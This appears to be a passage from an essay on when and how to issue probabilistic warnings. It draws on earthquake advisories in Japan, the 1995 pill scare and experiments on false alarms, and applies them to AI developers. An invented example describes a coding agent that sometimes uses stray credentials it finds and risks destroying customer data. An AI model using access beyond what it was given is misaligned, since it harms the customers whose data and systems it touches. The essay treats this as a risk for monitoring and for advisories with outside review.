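The true probability might be 0.05% or 5% instead of 0.5%. At 0.05%, the notice costs $20 million and averts an expected loss of only $5 million, which wastes $15 million. At 5%, withholding the notice saves $20 million but adds $500 million to the expected loss. Because the second mistake costs far more, the developer should send the notice unless it is fairly sure that the lower figure is right.

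If the three figures are equally likely, the average probability is 1.85%, well above the middle estimate. The notice passes more easily and the shutdown still fails. But the average depends almost entirely on the 5%, which may be the figure with the least evidence behind it. At 5%, even a shutdown would be justified if it prevented all the damage, so the developer would have good reason to find out quickly whether that figure is realistic.

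Woo handles this uncertainty in earthquake forecasting by estimating how confident officials can be that a measure's benefits exceed its costs. He allows for up to tenfold errors in either direction, both in the probability and in the ratio of loss to cost. His confidence is 60% if the best estimate of the benefit is one to two times the cost, 70% for two to five times, 80% for five to ten times and 90% above that. The patch notice, with a benefit 2.5 times its cost, gets 70%. Woo's percentages look cautious, since his stated assumptions would give about 80%.

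One of those assumptions may fail for AI. Woo treats errors in the probability and in the loss as unrelated, because earthquakes, unlike terrorists, are no more likely to strike when they would kill the most people. Attackers who use AI can also choose when to strike. Suppose that in half of weeks the probability is 0.1% and the avertable loss is $5 billion, and in the other half they are 0.9% and $15 billion. The averages are still 0.5% and $10 billion, but the expected loss is $70 million instead of $50 million. Accidental AI failures need not follow this pattern.

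### Whether to wait a day

Scientists often prefer to wait for better evidence, partly because nobody can then accuse them of causing a false alarm. Marzocchi and Woo argue that waiting may suit a volcanologist but not the people living on the volcano. In 1999, volcanologists at Tungurahua in Ecuador chose instead to give an early alert, which led to a temporary evacuation and somewhat damaged their credibility.

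Marzocchi and Woo also offer a rule for officials who have already passed the threshold and wonder whether to wait for the next bulletin. They should evacuate at once if

extra share of people left behind because of the delay > O × C ÷ L

where O is the odds that the danger will fall rather than rise by then. With even odds and the 10% threshold for Vesuvius, waiting is a mistake if it would leave more than an extra 10% of residents behind. Around Naples, where traffic could come to a standstill, a delay of a day or two might well do that. The formula probably favours leaving too early, though, because it counts the full loss whenever the danger rises, as if an eruption were then certain.

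For the software flaw, we can calculate the value of waiting. Suppose a day of testing will show whether the attack works on ordinary servers. There is a 20% chance that it does, which would raise the probability to 2.3%, and an 80% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 0.05%. (The average is still 0.5%.) If we waited, we could no longer prevent a tenth of the avertable damage, because some users would install the patch too late.

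| Choice | Expected benefit minus cost |
| --- | --- |
| Send the notice now | $30 million |
| Wait a day, then send it only if the attack works | $37 million |
| Send it now, and withdraw it if the attack doesn't work | $40 million |

Waiting is better than sending an irrevocable notice because the developer will probably discover that it can save the $20 million. If the delay allowed more than about a quarter of the preventable damage to happen, sending the notice now would be better. Once attackers are trying to exploit a flaw, a day's delay could easily allow that much damage.

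The third choice depends on the requested action being temporary, such as turning off a feature, with a burden that builds up evenly over the week and stops when users turn the feature back on. The developer can then act immediately and still use the test. An installed patch is harder to undo, and users can't recover the hours they spent installing it.

In this example, a shutdown would not be justified even if it could be reversed after a day. One day offline would cost about $286 million (a seventh of the cost for the week), more than the $250 million in damage expected over the entire week.

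### When the possible loss is immense

The rule has a problem when L is very large. At $1 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. A $2 billion shutdown that would prevent human extinction would then be justified at any probability above 1 in 4 million. Nobody can show that the weekly chance of an AI catastrophe is lower than that, since a few years without one can't even rule out a weekly chance of 1%. The rule would therefore seem to require a shutdown every week.

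It would also require many other things. An opponent could claim a 1 in 4 million chance that the same shutdown would stop AI from helping to prevent a deadly pandemic. With probabilities this small, no one can tell which claim deserves more weight. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over.

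A rule of ignoring every probability below some limit, such as one in a million, would work badly. A thousand separate dangers of one in a million each add up to about 0.1%, and anyone could escape the limit by dividing a danger into smaller parts. Satellite operators also show that it can be sensible to respond to a chance of 1 in 100,000, though they calculate that chance from measurements of where the satellites are and begin their response with a conversation.

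A better reply is to require credible evidence before acting on an estimate. At the least, somebody should be able to describe how the harm would happen and point to a sign that it is more likely now than last month. Besides avoiding inconvenient conclusions, this requirement guards against unreliable estimates. If a chance of 1 in 4 million comes from untested judgement, the true figure could be a thousand times lower, and nothing in the calculation would show it.

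Requiring evidence before acting is risky because a new kind of harm may give little evidence before it happens. A company could also use the requirement as an excuse not to act, particularly if it holds the evidence and hasn't examined it properly. It seems reasonable to me to require more evidence for more disruptive measures. For example, a single worrying log entry can justify a day of testing, but not a shutdown.

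Warnings also do harm when the threat doesn't materialize. In the worked case, suppose that later notices would avert $1 billion of damage, and that one more unnecessary notice makes 2% of users ignore them. That adds as much as $20 million to the cost of the notice and raises its threshold to as much as 0.4%. A probability of 0.5% still justifies the notice, but only narrowly. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) shows the problem with alerts that have no downside. The intelligence analyst in its model would immediately issue the most serious one available.

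An ordinary cost like $20 million can't outweigh a loss of $8 quadrillion. But if constant warnings make people ignore the one that could have prevented the catastrophe, the size of that loss is also a reason not to warn. Warning every week could therefore be more dangerous than warning less often, even if extinction is the only outcome that matters.

Officials often don't need to settle the argument if they choose cheap measures first. They can start with the measures that avert the most loss for each dollar, then ask what the next one would add. Woo's list for a seismic crisis includes collecting better data and improving emergency preparations, both far cheaper than an evacuation. A developer could read its logs, run more tests and put staff on call. Starting with cheap measures doesn't help if only a drastic one would work.

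For those cases, *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) suggests a useful way to handle rare, extreme losses that nobody can measure, which is to try different loss sizes and see when action becomes worth its cost. At a probability of 0.5%, the $2 billion shutdown is worth its cost only if it would prevent more than $400 billion in losses. Anterola and colleagues' rough estimate of worldwide cyber damage is $500 billion a year. Someone arguing for the shutdown would therefore have to explain how one flaw could do about ten months' worth of that damage. They might be able to, and others could check the explanation.

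### Informing people without telling them what to do

A probability too low to justify any official measure can still be high enough for some people to act on. In the L'Aquila illustration, the higher ETAS forecast gave a person in one of the weakest houses a 0.0005% chance of dying that day. This was a tenth of the probability needed to justify an evacuation costing $50 per person. But a family who could stay with relatives for a $2 bus ticket each had a threshold of 0.0002%, so leaving would have been worth it.

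The finding that an evacuation would not have been cost-effective therefore does not justify the statement that there was "no danger". Officials could have published the raised probability without ordering anyone to leave. The preset thresholds that Jordan and colleagues called for apply only to the actions officials take. Douglas and Azarbakht want authorities to recommend measures without necessarily requiring them. They add that even poor communication may preserve public trust better than silence, because it respects people's right to know.

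The same applies to the software flaw. A bank with a spare system might be able to take the affected servers offline with almost no disruption, while a hospital might put patients at risk by doing so. The developer doesn't know how much harm a shutdown would do to each customer, so it can't calculate a threshold for them. It could say that it puts the chance of a mass attack this week at about 0.5%, recommends installing the patch today, and does not think the danger justifies shutting down the service. A customer that disagrees about the shutdown can still switch off its own servers.

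A notice takes up people's attention, and its details may help an attacker. These drawbacks can be a reason to leave out technical details or to tell defenders first. But a developer can't justify silence merely by showing that a shutdown would cost too much.

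## How Japan issues warnings at a probability of about one per cent

Since August 2024, Japan's government has told people along its Pacific coast three times that an enormous earthquake had become more likely. Each time, the official estimate of the chance for the following week was about 1% or less, and the government asked nobody to evacuate. It issued the advisories under two standing schemes, one for the Nankai Trough off southern Japan and one for the trenches off Hokkaido and northern Honshu. For both, officials had decided in advance what would trigger an advisory, what people should do and when it would end.

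### From the earthquake to the announcement

The Nankai Trough is a trench about 800 km long where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. *Japan's magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning* (Toda, Stein and Sevilgen, 2024) reports that earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more strike there every 100 to 200 years. Naoshi Hirata, the seismologist who chairs the Japan Meteorological Agency's expert panel on the trough, describes the agency's procedure in *はじめて発表された南海トラフ地震臨時情報*. The agency continuously monitors the zone where a giant earthquake could start and a strip about 50 km wide beyond it. It convenes the panel if an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more strikes in this area, or if the plates begin an unusual slow slip.

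At 16:42 on 8 August 2024, an earthquake above that mark struck off Miyazaki, at the south-western end of the zone. The agency announced at 17:00 that it was investigating, the panel met at 17:30, and the advisory went out at 19:15. An advisory requires a *moment magnitude* of at least 7.0, and the Miyazaki earthquake measured exactly that. Moment magnitude reflects how much the fault slipped and takes longer to calculate than the magnitude in the first news reports.

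The Nankai scheme also has a stronger alert, for use after an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on the plate boundary. Hirata told The Japan Times that the chance of a second such earthquake is then roughly 10%. Under this alert, the government would urge people in the most exposed areas to leave if they might not have time to escape once an earthquake struck.

The northern scheme began in December 2022. It also requires a moment magnitude of 7.0, in or near the zone where a giant earthquake could start. In the Japan Meteorological Agency's *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報について* (2025), "near" has an exact meaning. The agency draws a circle around the epicentre with a radius of L kilometres, where

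log₁₀ L = 0.5 × moment magnitude − 1.85

L, the estimated length of fault that broke, is 45 km for a moment magnitude of 7.0 and 71 km for 7.4. The expert check therefore mostly involves measuring the first earthquake more carefully, and takes less than three hours. The government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion gives the times in *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8* (2025) and *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20*.

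| | Nankai, August 2024 | Northern, December 2025 | Northern, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude of first earthquake | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Time to the advisory | 2 h 33 min | 2 h 45 min | about 2 h 40 min |
| Chance of a giant earthquake within a week | about 0.4% | about 1% | about 1% |
| Background probability for a week | about 0.1% | about 0.1% | about 0.1% |
| Probability gain | 4–5 | 10 | 10 |

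### Where the percentages come from

The Nankai figure comes from counting past earthquakes. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報（巨大地震注意）* (2024), the world had 1,437 earthquakes of moment magnitude 7.0 or more between 1904 and 2014. Six of them were followed within seven days by an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more in the same region.

6 ÷ 1,437 = 0.4%

The background figure in the table comes from the official long-term estimate, a 70–80% chance of a magnitude 8 or 9 earthquake within 30 years. Spread evenly over that period, this is 0.08% to 0.10% a week. Jiji Press' *Many in Japan Urged to Stay Ready to Evacuate after Aomori Quake* (2025) reports that for the northern scheme the government itself publishes the raised and background figures, 1% and 0.1%.

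These figures are rough. The Nankai figure rests on only six cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.9%. The northern 1% also comes from worldwide statistics, yet it is more than twice as high. The background rate is no more certain. Takeshi Sagiya of Nagoya University told The Japan Times that without certain speculative models the 30-year probability could fall to 30% or lower. That would be about 0.02% a week, which would raise the gain from 4 or 5 to nearly 20, although the probability for the week of the advisory would still be 0.4%.

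A worldwide count also leaves out what seismologists know about the particular fault. Toda and colleagues point out that earthquakes of about magnitude 7 struck roughly the same place off Miyazaki in 1931, 1961 and 1996, probably without triggering a larger one. They calculated that the 2024 earthquake added a tiny stress to the part of the fault that broke in 1946, about a tenth of what usually produces more earthquakes. They thought a giant earthquake was highly unlikely to follow. They would have considered an advisory, or even the stronger alert, fully justified if the same earthquake had struck inside the area that broke in 1944 and 1946.

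The fixed trigger treats both cases alike, but it spares officials from having to decide under pressure whether a particular cluster is worth frightening people about, the decision that went wrong in L'Aquila. The rule can also rule out a warning after a violent earthquake, as it did on 25 June 2026. That earthquake shook part of Aomori more violently than the April earthquake had shaken anywhere, and its ordinary magnitude was 7.2, slightly higher than that of the Miyazaki earthquake. But its moment magnitude was 6.8, and less than three hours later the agency announced, in *令和８年６月25日07時30分頃の岩手県沖の地震に伴う北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報に係る調査結果について* (2026), that it had not met the criteria.

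The same day, the Earthquake Research Committee's *Evaluation of Earthquake Offshore of Iwate Prefecture on June 25, 2026* (2026) put the chance of another earthquake of similar size at 10–20% and advised about a week of caution where the shaking had been strong. So residents heard that they should be careful even though a giant earthquake was not unusually likely by the scheme's test. Without that advice, they could easily have taken the announcement as reassurance.

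### What the government asks for, and for how long

The northern scheme has the more specific list of precautions. The Cabinet Office's *Megaquakes along the Japan and Chishima Trenches* (2025) advises people to sleep in clothes they could run in, keep an emergency kit by the bed and turn up the volume on their phones. It also advises families to stay in the same room as children and elderly relatives, check their evacuation route and be ready to leave at the first tremor or tsunami warning.

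The government also states that it is not asking for early evacuation, train suspensions or school closures, according to Jiji Press. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office began asking people not to stockpile goods or spread unverified information, because people had done both after the Nankai advisory.

The Nankai advice in 2024 was harder to follow. The government told people to carry on with daily life while checking their supplies, furniture and evacuation routes. Hirata says it did not recommend cancelling trips or avoiding the coast. But the official guidelines quoted in Ohtani and Hayashi's *2024年8月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果* also mention keeping away from dangerous places as far as possible. A family with a beach hotel booked for that week could have read this as a reason to cancel.

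Each advisory ends on a fixed schedule, so nobody has to declare the danger over. Under the Nankai plan, the special call for caution runs for 168 hours after the earthquake and stops at the next full hour, according to the Cabinet Office and Japan Meteorological Agency's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報（巨大地震注意）に伴う政府としての特別な注意の呼びかけの終了について* (2024). The northern advisories have followed the same timetable. On the morning of 27 April 2026, the day the second one was due to end, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Hokkaido. The agency did not think it was directly linked to the earlier earthquake, and the advisory ended at 17:00 as planned. Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026) quotes a Cabinet Office official warning that the end of the advisory "doesn't mean that a major earthquake will no longer occur".

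Toda and colleagues note that the probability falls gradually, so the fault doesn't suddenly become safe after a week. By the Omori law, the extra danger on the eighth day should be about an eighth of what it was on the first. The Cabinet Office says it chose a week because people can't keep up special precautions for much longer. When the advisory ends, people can stop sleeping in their clothes, but the government asks them to keep furniture fixed to the wall and water in the cupboard.

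### Closed beaches and a quarter who did nothing

The first advisory came just before Obon, one of Japan's busiest holiday periods. In Kochi, on the threatened coast, at least 9,400 people cancelled hotel bookings, and a local hotel union estimated the lost revenue at about 140 million yen ($948,000), according to AFP's *Thousands cancel trips in Japan after megaquake alert* (2024). Some towns closed their beaches. Shirahama shut its outdoor hot springs for a week and cancelled its fireworks. Trains ran more slowly, and shoppers emptied shelves even in Tokyo, which was outside the danger area. The Associated Press' *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion* quotes a caregiver who did not know "how to be prepared and to still live normally".

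The town of Kuroshio, where the government's worst-case tsunami is 34 metres high, opened 30 shelters. Four days later the agency's experts reported finding no abnormal activity that pointed to a giant earthquake, and the town closed all but two. The report was accurate, but a giant earthquake can come without any abnormal activity beforehand. A better reason for closing shelters was that four days had passed without one.

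Most people changed their behaviour very little. Ohtani and Hayashi surveyed 3,200 people online within a week of the advisory's end and analysed the answers from seven prefectures, leaving out Tokyo. Of these people, 24.7% had taken no action. Nearly half had watched the news on television, and 23% had checked their emergency kit, but only 5.2% had moved to a safer part of the home to sleep. Some 14.5% had bought extra food or fuel, the last-minute rush that the guidelines were meant to prevent. The survey excluded anyone who had not heard of the advisory, so the share of the whole population that did nothing was probably higher.

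Ohtani and Hayashi conclude that the advisory did little for preparedness. Their own figures leave some room for doubt, because the share of people storing drinking water had risen from 53% to 65% since they asked similar questions a year earlier, and the share storing food from 42% to 52%. However, a destructive earthquake hit the Noto Peninsula in January 2024, between the two surveys, and may account for much of the rise. For most precautions, fewer people said they would take them next time than had said so before the first advisory, though over 70% wanted the advisories to continue.

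The northern advisories caused less trouble. Jiji Press' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* reports that a Cabinet Office official said in December 2025 that people had accepted the first one calmly. The clearer list of what not to do may have helped, but the timing may have too, since neither advisory fell during the Obon holiday.

Rikuzentakata, a city devastated by the 2011 tsunami, surveyed 1,000 adults after the April 2026 advisory, and 47% responded. 菅野 (2026), in *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*, reports that 31% of respondents had done nothing and 25% had stayed ready to flee at once. Six people used the shelter the city opened. Even so, 90% of respondents considered the advisories necessary.

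### Whether the advisories are worth the disruption

Manabu Hashimoto, a former director of Kyoto University's Disaster Prevention Research Institute, puts the probability for the Nankai advisory at 0.5% to 0.6%, which he thinks is too low to justify the disruption. He also expects people to grow complacent if advisories become regular. He thinks they should always prepare as though a major earthquake could happen at any moment.

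That is good advice about furniture and drinking water. It doesn't work for sleeping fully dressed, which few people would do all year but many could manage for a week. The government separates special precautions from everyday ones, which answers this part of Hashimoto's objection, at least for people who follow the advice.

His worry about complacency is harder to dismiss. No giant earthquake followed any of the three advisories, and the official figures put the chance of that at about 98%. If each advisory carries a 1% chance, residents would have to live through 69 of them to have an even chance of seeing a giant earthquake follow one. Yoshio Nakamura, who heads Rikuzentakata's disaster office, expects people to get used to the advisories but does not yet know what habit they will form. They might check their supplies each time, or stop bothering once they learn that nothing happens if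 they don't.

Hashimoto also objects to singling out particular regions. Before the 1995 Kobe earthquake, the government focused on the Tokai region further east, and he says this led people around Kobe to think an earthquake there was unlikely. A map of the places in danger can reassure people who live elsewhere.

The count of six in 1,437 is a fairer guide to how useful an advisory is than the memorable cases the schemes' defenders can cite. In March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off the Sanriku coast two days before the magnitude 9.0 earthquake and its tsunami, and no scheme then existed to tell people that the first might lead to a larger one. In 1963, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Etorofu Island preceded one of magnitude 8.5 by about 18 hours.

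The government's worst case for a Nankai earthquake is 323,000 deaths. If precautions taken during the advisory prevented 1% of those, they would save about 3,230 lives. At a probability of 0.4%, that is 13 lives on average, worth $13 million at the $1 million per life used in the L'Aquila studies. Kochi's hotels lost less than $1 million, but Kochi was only one of many places affected, and most giant earthquakes would kill fewer people than the worst case. On this rough calculation, the advisory's benefits could easily fall short of its losses if hardly anyone sleeps somewhere safer, or comfortably exceed them if many people do and fewer cancel their holidays.

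Shinichi Sakai of the University of Tokyo accepts that the first advisory was a kind of experiment and thinks the government should keep refining the system through drills. Sagiya dislikes the idea of using citizens as experimental subjects. But leaving people uninformed after a large earthquake would also affect them, and officials would learn less from it.

### An AI advisory on the same pattern

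This approach suits the coding agent in the earlier invented example, because its developer can count both the warning sign and the harm. That agent used stray credentials in 0.04% of its runs, so the developer could set the trigger at ten times that rate, or 0.4% of runs over any 24 hours.

Suppose a customer runs the agent 200 times a week. In an ordinary week, it has a 0.1% chance of destroying the customer's data. If stray credentials become ten times as common and remain as dangerous, the chance rises to about 0.46%. Both figures happen to be close to those for the Nankai Trough.

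A named panel, including someone from outside the company, would then have three hours to check whether the increase was real or came from a change in how the logs recorded credentials. If it was real, the panel would publish the advisory with both probabilities. It would ask customers to make a fresh backup, remove unused access tokens from files the agent can read, and require a person's approval before the agent deletes anything. The advisory would also state that customers need not stop using the agent. It would expire after seven days unless the rate was still above the trigger.

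Japan used records of 1,437 earlier earthquakes to estimate roughly how often a larger one would follow its trigger. A developer could compile a similar count by running its trigger privately for a few months and recording what followed, though it would have to start again whenever it replaced the model. Nobody could compile such a count for AI-assisted epidemics.

The measurement is also easier to manipulate. Seismologists in other countries recorded the Miyazaki earthquake and could calculate its magnitude themselves, but a developer's logs are private. A company that found a rate of 0.41% would have a motive to change its definition of a stray credential. The definition would need to be written down beforehand, and the outside member of the panel would need direct access to the logs.

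### Dangers that do not fade after a week

Unlike the extra danger after an earthquake, which fades on its own, a software flaw stays until somebody repairs it, and it can become more dangerous once a published fix shows attackers where to look. A one-week advisory about the PHP flaws would have expired while many servers still lacked the fixes. Renewing it every week is also a problem, because just over half of the people in Ohtani and Hayashi's survey had lost their sense of danger within three days.

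The Cabinet Office's reason for choosing a week still applies, because engineers can't stay on call every night indefinitely, just as families can't keep sleeping in their clothes. A sensible AI advisory would set an end date for tiring precautions like these, but not for the request to install the fix. On that date, the panel would have to publish how many systems remained unrepaired and either propose a lasting protection or explain why none was needed.

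Some dangers do not pass with time. If a developer releases a model that anyone can download, and people then find that it gives real help with building a biological weapon, copies will remain in circulation. An advisory would either lapse while the danger continued or become permanent, so lasting protections such as DNA screening suit such dangers better.

Japan could also name the 182 municipalities that its northern advisories covered. A coding agent's developer can go further and write to each customer directly, but some customers will have built the agent into their own products, whose users may not know it is there. A downloaded model has no customer list, and the people at risk from a biological weapon could be anywhere. A family on the Sanriku coast can at least put its shoes by the bed in case it has to evacuate, but most people at risk from a biological weapon would have nothing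 useful to do that week.

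## How to word a large increase in a small chance

The developer in the coding-agent example would report that the chance of losing data is 0.1% in an ordinary week and about 0.46% this week. Its press office could word this as "the danger has more than quadrupled" or "more than 99% of customers will be fine". Both statements are true, but a customer who reads only the first will probably take more precautions than one who reads only the second.

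In the Commission's example, "a hundred times more likely than usual" and "a 99% chance that nothing happens" likewise describe the same forecast. The first statement leaves out the current probability, while the second leaves out the background probability, so people can't tell from it that this week is unusual. Officials in L'Aquila also left out the background probability. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) cites L'Aquila as a case where people needed a comparison with the normal level of risk, and it advises giving such a comparison only alongside the absolute risk.

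### The British pill warning of 1995

Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines made the opposite omission. On 19 October 1995 it warned that third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of venous thromboembolism, a blood clot in a vein, compared with older pills. It sent 190,000 letters to doctors, pharmacists and public health directors, and the news media covered the warning heavily.

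The studies behind the warning had found about one clot for every 7,000 women on the older pills and two for every 7,000 on the newer ones. The 100% increase was therefore one extra clot per 7,000 women. The Independent's *Health* gives slightly different figures, 15 and 25 per 100,000, or one extra clot per 10,000. In the same article, a commentator named Furedi points out that the research also showed the newer pills were safer than anyone had realised, so the government could have announced the findings as good news.

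Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, estimated the effect by comparing pregnancies that began shortly before the announcement with those that began shortly after. Over the next five months, conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by 9% and births by 6–7%. Women under 25 and poorer women accounted for most of the increase. Laurance (1997), in *Health*, reported an estimate of 10,000 extra abortions, and a later estimate was about 13,600 in the following year.

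At one extra clot per 7,000 women, 70 million women would have had to change pills to prevent 10,000 clots, which is more than the population of Britain. The doubling may not have been real, since Del Bono and colleagues say later research disproved it.

It is harder to say how much of the damage came from the missing base figure, because everyone in the country heard much the same warning and there is no comparison group that read "one in 7,000". *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) also found that the number of women with a prescription for the pill hardly changed. Most of the change in prescriptions was from newer pills to older ones. But a woman who threw away her packet and started a different pill a few weeks later might look the same in prescription records as one who switched correctly. The paper recommends that future warnings explain that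 the pill can fail if women switch incorrectly. Clear instructions might have prevented some of the pregnancies even with "double" still in the headline.

### How people respond to a percentage and to a comparison with normal

An experiment at the University of Washington tested how people decide when they see only half of the information. The researchers analysed the decisions of 286 students, who each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. On one night there was a chance of extreme cold, 0°F (−18°C) or below. A special salt treatment cost $2,000, and failing to use it in extreme cold cost $12,000. The treatment was worth buying under the cost-loss rule if the probability of extreme cold was above 2,000 ÷ 12,000, or about 17%.

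All the students saw a temperature forecast. One group also saw the probability of extreme cold. Another saw how the odds compared with a typical winter night, for example "13.5 times greater". (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When the forecast probability and the typical probability are both small, the ratio of the odds nearly equals the probability gain.) The table gives the share of each group that bought the treatment.

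| What the students saw | 10% chance | 17% chance | 24% chance | 31% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature and probability | 15% | 17% | 18% | 29% |
| Temperature and odds compared with normal | 41% | 65% | 91% | 91% |
| Temperature only | 28% | 38% | 74% | 83% |

Buying the treatment was a mistake in the first column and correct in the other three. Most students who saw a probability of 24% took no precaution, although the possible loss easily justified one. They did worse than the students who were given no probability. Perhaps they reasoned that a 24% chance means the cold probably won't come, which is true, but the salt could still be worth buying.

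The comparison with a normal night produced far more correct decisions, but it also led 41% of students to buy the treatment when it wasn't worth the money. The comparison seems to have made people more cautious in general. That helps when a precaution requires little effort relative to the danger, as with an urgent software patch, but does harm when the precaution is something like abandoning a reliable contraceptive. On ordinary nights, when the only question was whether the road would freeze, the students who saw probabilities made the best decisions.

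No group in this experiment saw both figures together, and each cell of the table is based on only about 24 students. Even the lowest probability tested was ten times the 1% in Japan's northern advisories. The main reason to publish both figures is therefore that each leaves something out. The idea is old in weather forecasting. *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events* suggested telling people how much more likely than usual a rare event is, because the probability itself seldom gets high.

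### Making 1 in 100 feel different from 1 in 1,000

Very small probabilities tend to feel alike. In *Communicating Seismic Risk Information* (2022), Savadori, Ronzani and colleagues asked 562 people in Britain to imagine that a trusted government agency had told them their chance of experiencing a damaging earthquake in the next seven days. Two of the five researchers worked for Italy's Civil Protection Department, whose deputy head had given the reassuring interview before the L'Aquila earthquake.

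Each participant read a probability of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Half also saw a list of the chances of more familiar misfortunes, such as food poisoning and drowning, which ranged from 1 in 50 to 1 in 50,000. People who read "1 in 100" felt significantly more at risk than people who read "1 in 1,000" only if they had seen the list.

The comparisons did not make people more worried overall, and most participants thought the agency was simply trying to inform them. But they also made no difference to how many precautions people said they would take. Even a hundredfold difference in probability changed the average feeling of risk by only about one point on a seven-point scale. However, 91% of the participants had never felt an earthquake, so people in a town that has been shaking for weeks might react differently.

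An AI company should be careful with risk comparisons. Savadori and colleagues mention earlier researchers' concern that comparisons can backfire if the public suspects someone is using them to play down a danger. A company invites that suspicion if it says its product is less likely to hurt you than a swimming pool. Comparing this week's risk with that of an ordinary week of using the same product is safer and more relevant to the decision.

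Words such as "unlikely" are a poor substitute for either figure. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites research showing that people differ widely in how they interpret such words, and differ less when a range of numbers appears alongside. "Unlikely (between 0.2% and 1%)" is therefore better than "unlikely". The choice between "1%" and "1 in 100" probably matters less, since students in another version of the salting game did about equally well with percentages and with frequencies.

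Maps can show where the danger is greatest, which a single number can't. The standard American tornado warning is an outline on a map, and everyone inside it gets the same warning although some are in more danger than others. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compared this outline with five formats that included probabilities, two of them with colours, and found that people understood the probabilistic formats better. *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps* (Schneider, McDowell and colleagues, 2022) tested three ways of showing uncertainty. Readers could tell from all three which areas were likely to have many aftershocks or none, but only one also helped them understand that an area with a very uncertain forecast could have more aftershocks than the map predicted.

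Agencies that publish aftershock forecasts have not settled on one format. *The U.S. Geological Survey's Guide to Communicating Aftershock Forecasts* (2025, draft) offers numbers, words, images, tables and maps for different users, and a standard sentence explaining that forecasts describe what can happen "but not precisely what will happen". The experts whom Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues consulted want agencies to design messages with the people who will use them. Mizrahi also says that researchers still need to test systematically how best to communicate unlikely events with severe consequences.

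### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used the salting game to study false alarms. This time salting cost $1,000 and an untreated frozen road cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the probability of frost was above 20%. A computer advised some students to salt whenever that probability reached 10%, and others only when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%. Between 53% and 68% of its alarms were false, depending on the threshold.

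Students trusted the advice somewhat less when it produced more false alarms, and those with the most false alarms also made the worst decisions. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which removed 11 of the 29 false alarms, didn't significantly change how well students followed the advice or how good their decisions were. Raising it to 40% didn't help either, perhaps because the computer then missed more frosts. Telling students the probability as well as the advice improved both how well they followed it and how good their decisions were.

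Early mistakes may damage trust more than later ones. In an earlier version of the game, students who first saw a run of inaccurate forecasts gave the better forecasts that came afterward an average trust rating of 2.36 out of 5. Students who saw the better forecasts first rated them 2.86. An AI company's first few public warnings may affect how customers receive later ones.

Bolton and Katok found a similar advantage for probabilities in a game that 240 students each played for 100 rounds. In each round, they could pay to avoid a possible loss or take the risk. Plain advice worked best when it told them to do what they would normally have done. When the situation called for something unusual, probabilities worked better, because a few false alarms discredited plain advice. Giving both kept most of the benefit of each. In a second study, explaining how the advice was calculated did not make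 up for leaving out the probability.

A warning of imminent danger is almost always a request to do something unusual, so these results support stating the probability. But they come from games in which alarms were right fairly often, so they don't show how people respond when 99 out of 100 warnings are false.

Tornado warnings provide evidence from real danger, though only about three-quarters of them are false alarms, far fewer than 99%. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 onwards in areas with more and fewer false alarms. It estimated that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for the tornado's strength and the length of the warning.

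Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found no such effect. The actual false-alarm rate in a person's county, about 88% on average, did not predict whether that person took protective action. It also didn't match how common people thought false alarms were. Strangely, people who believed false alarms were frequent were more likely to take shelter.

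The two results don't necessarily conflict. The survey relied on people's own reports of what they did, and deaths may depend on a small group who ignore warnings and whom a survey could easily miss. But places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure. Other surveys also disagree, and Lim and colleagues describe two that did find an effect. One, by Trainor and colleagues, found a link between a county's real false-alarm rate and people's behaviour. *False Alarms and Missed Events*, by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), found that both kinds of error reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond next time.

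Forecasters can't protect their reputations just by warning less. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a 2026 paper on volcanoes, points out that failures to warn at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 brought lasting criticism, while people later judged a 1970s evacuation at La Soufrière justified even though no eruption followed. The paper argues that people stop complying mainly when they mistake alerts for yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and that officials should present alerts as signs of raised risk.

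An AI developer could publish its record with every notice, for example: "This is our twentieth notice at a probability of about 1%. Harm has followed none of them, and we expected it to follow about one in a hundred." Customers might still tire of the notices, as some people in Japan seem to have after the first advisory, but they would have no reason to think the developer had been wrong twenty times.

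### Saying what to do

The salting experiments also show why a warning should recommend an action. When the probability was only just high enough to justify salting, students who saw the probability alone salted less often than students who did not see it. Advice helped most in these cases. A customer who reads "0.5%" can't easily tell whether that is a lot, and the developer has usually thought about it for longer.

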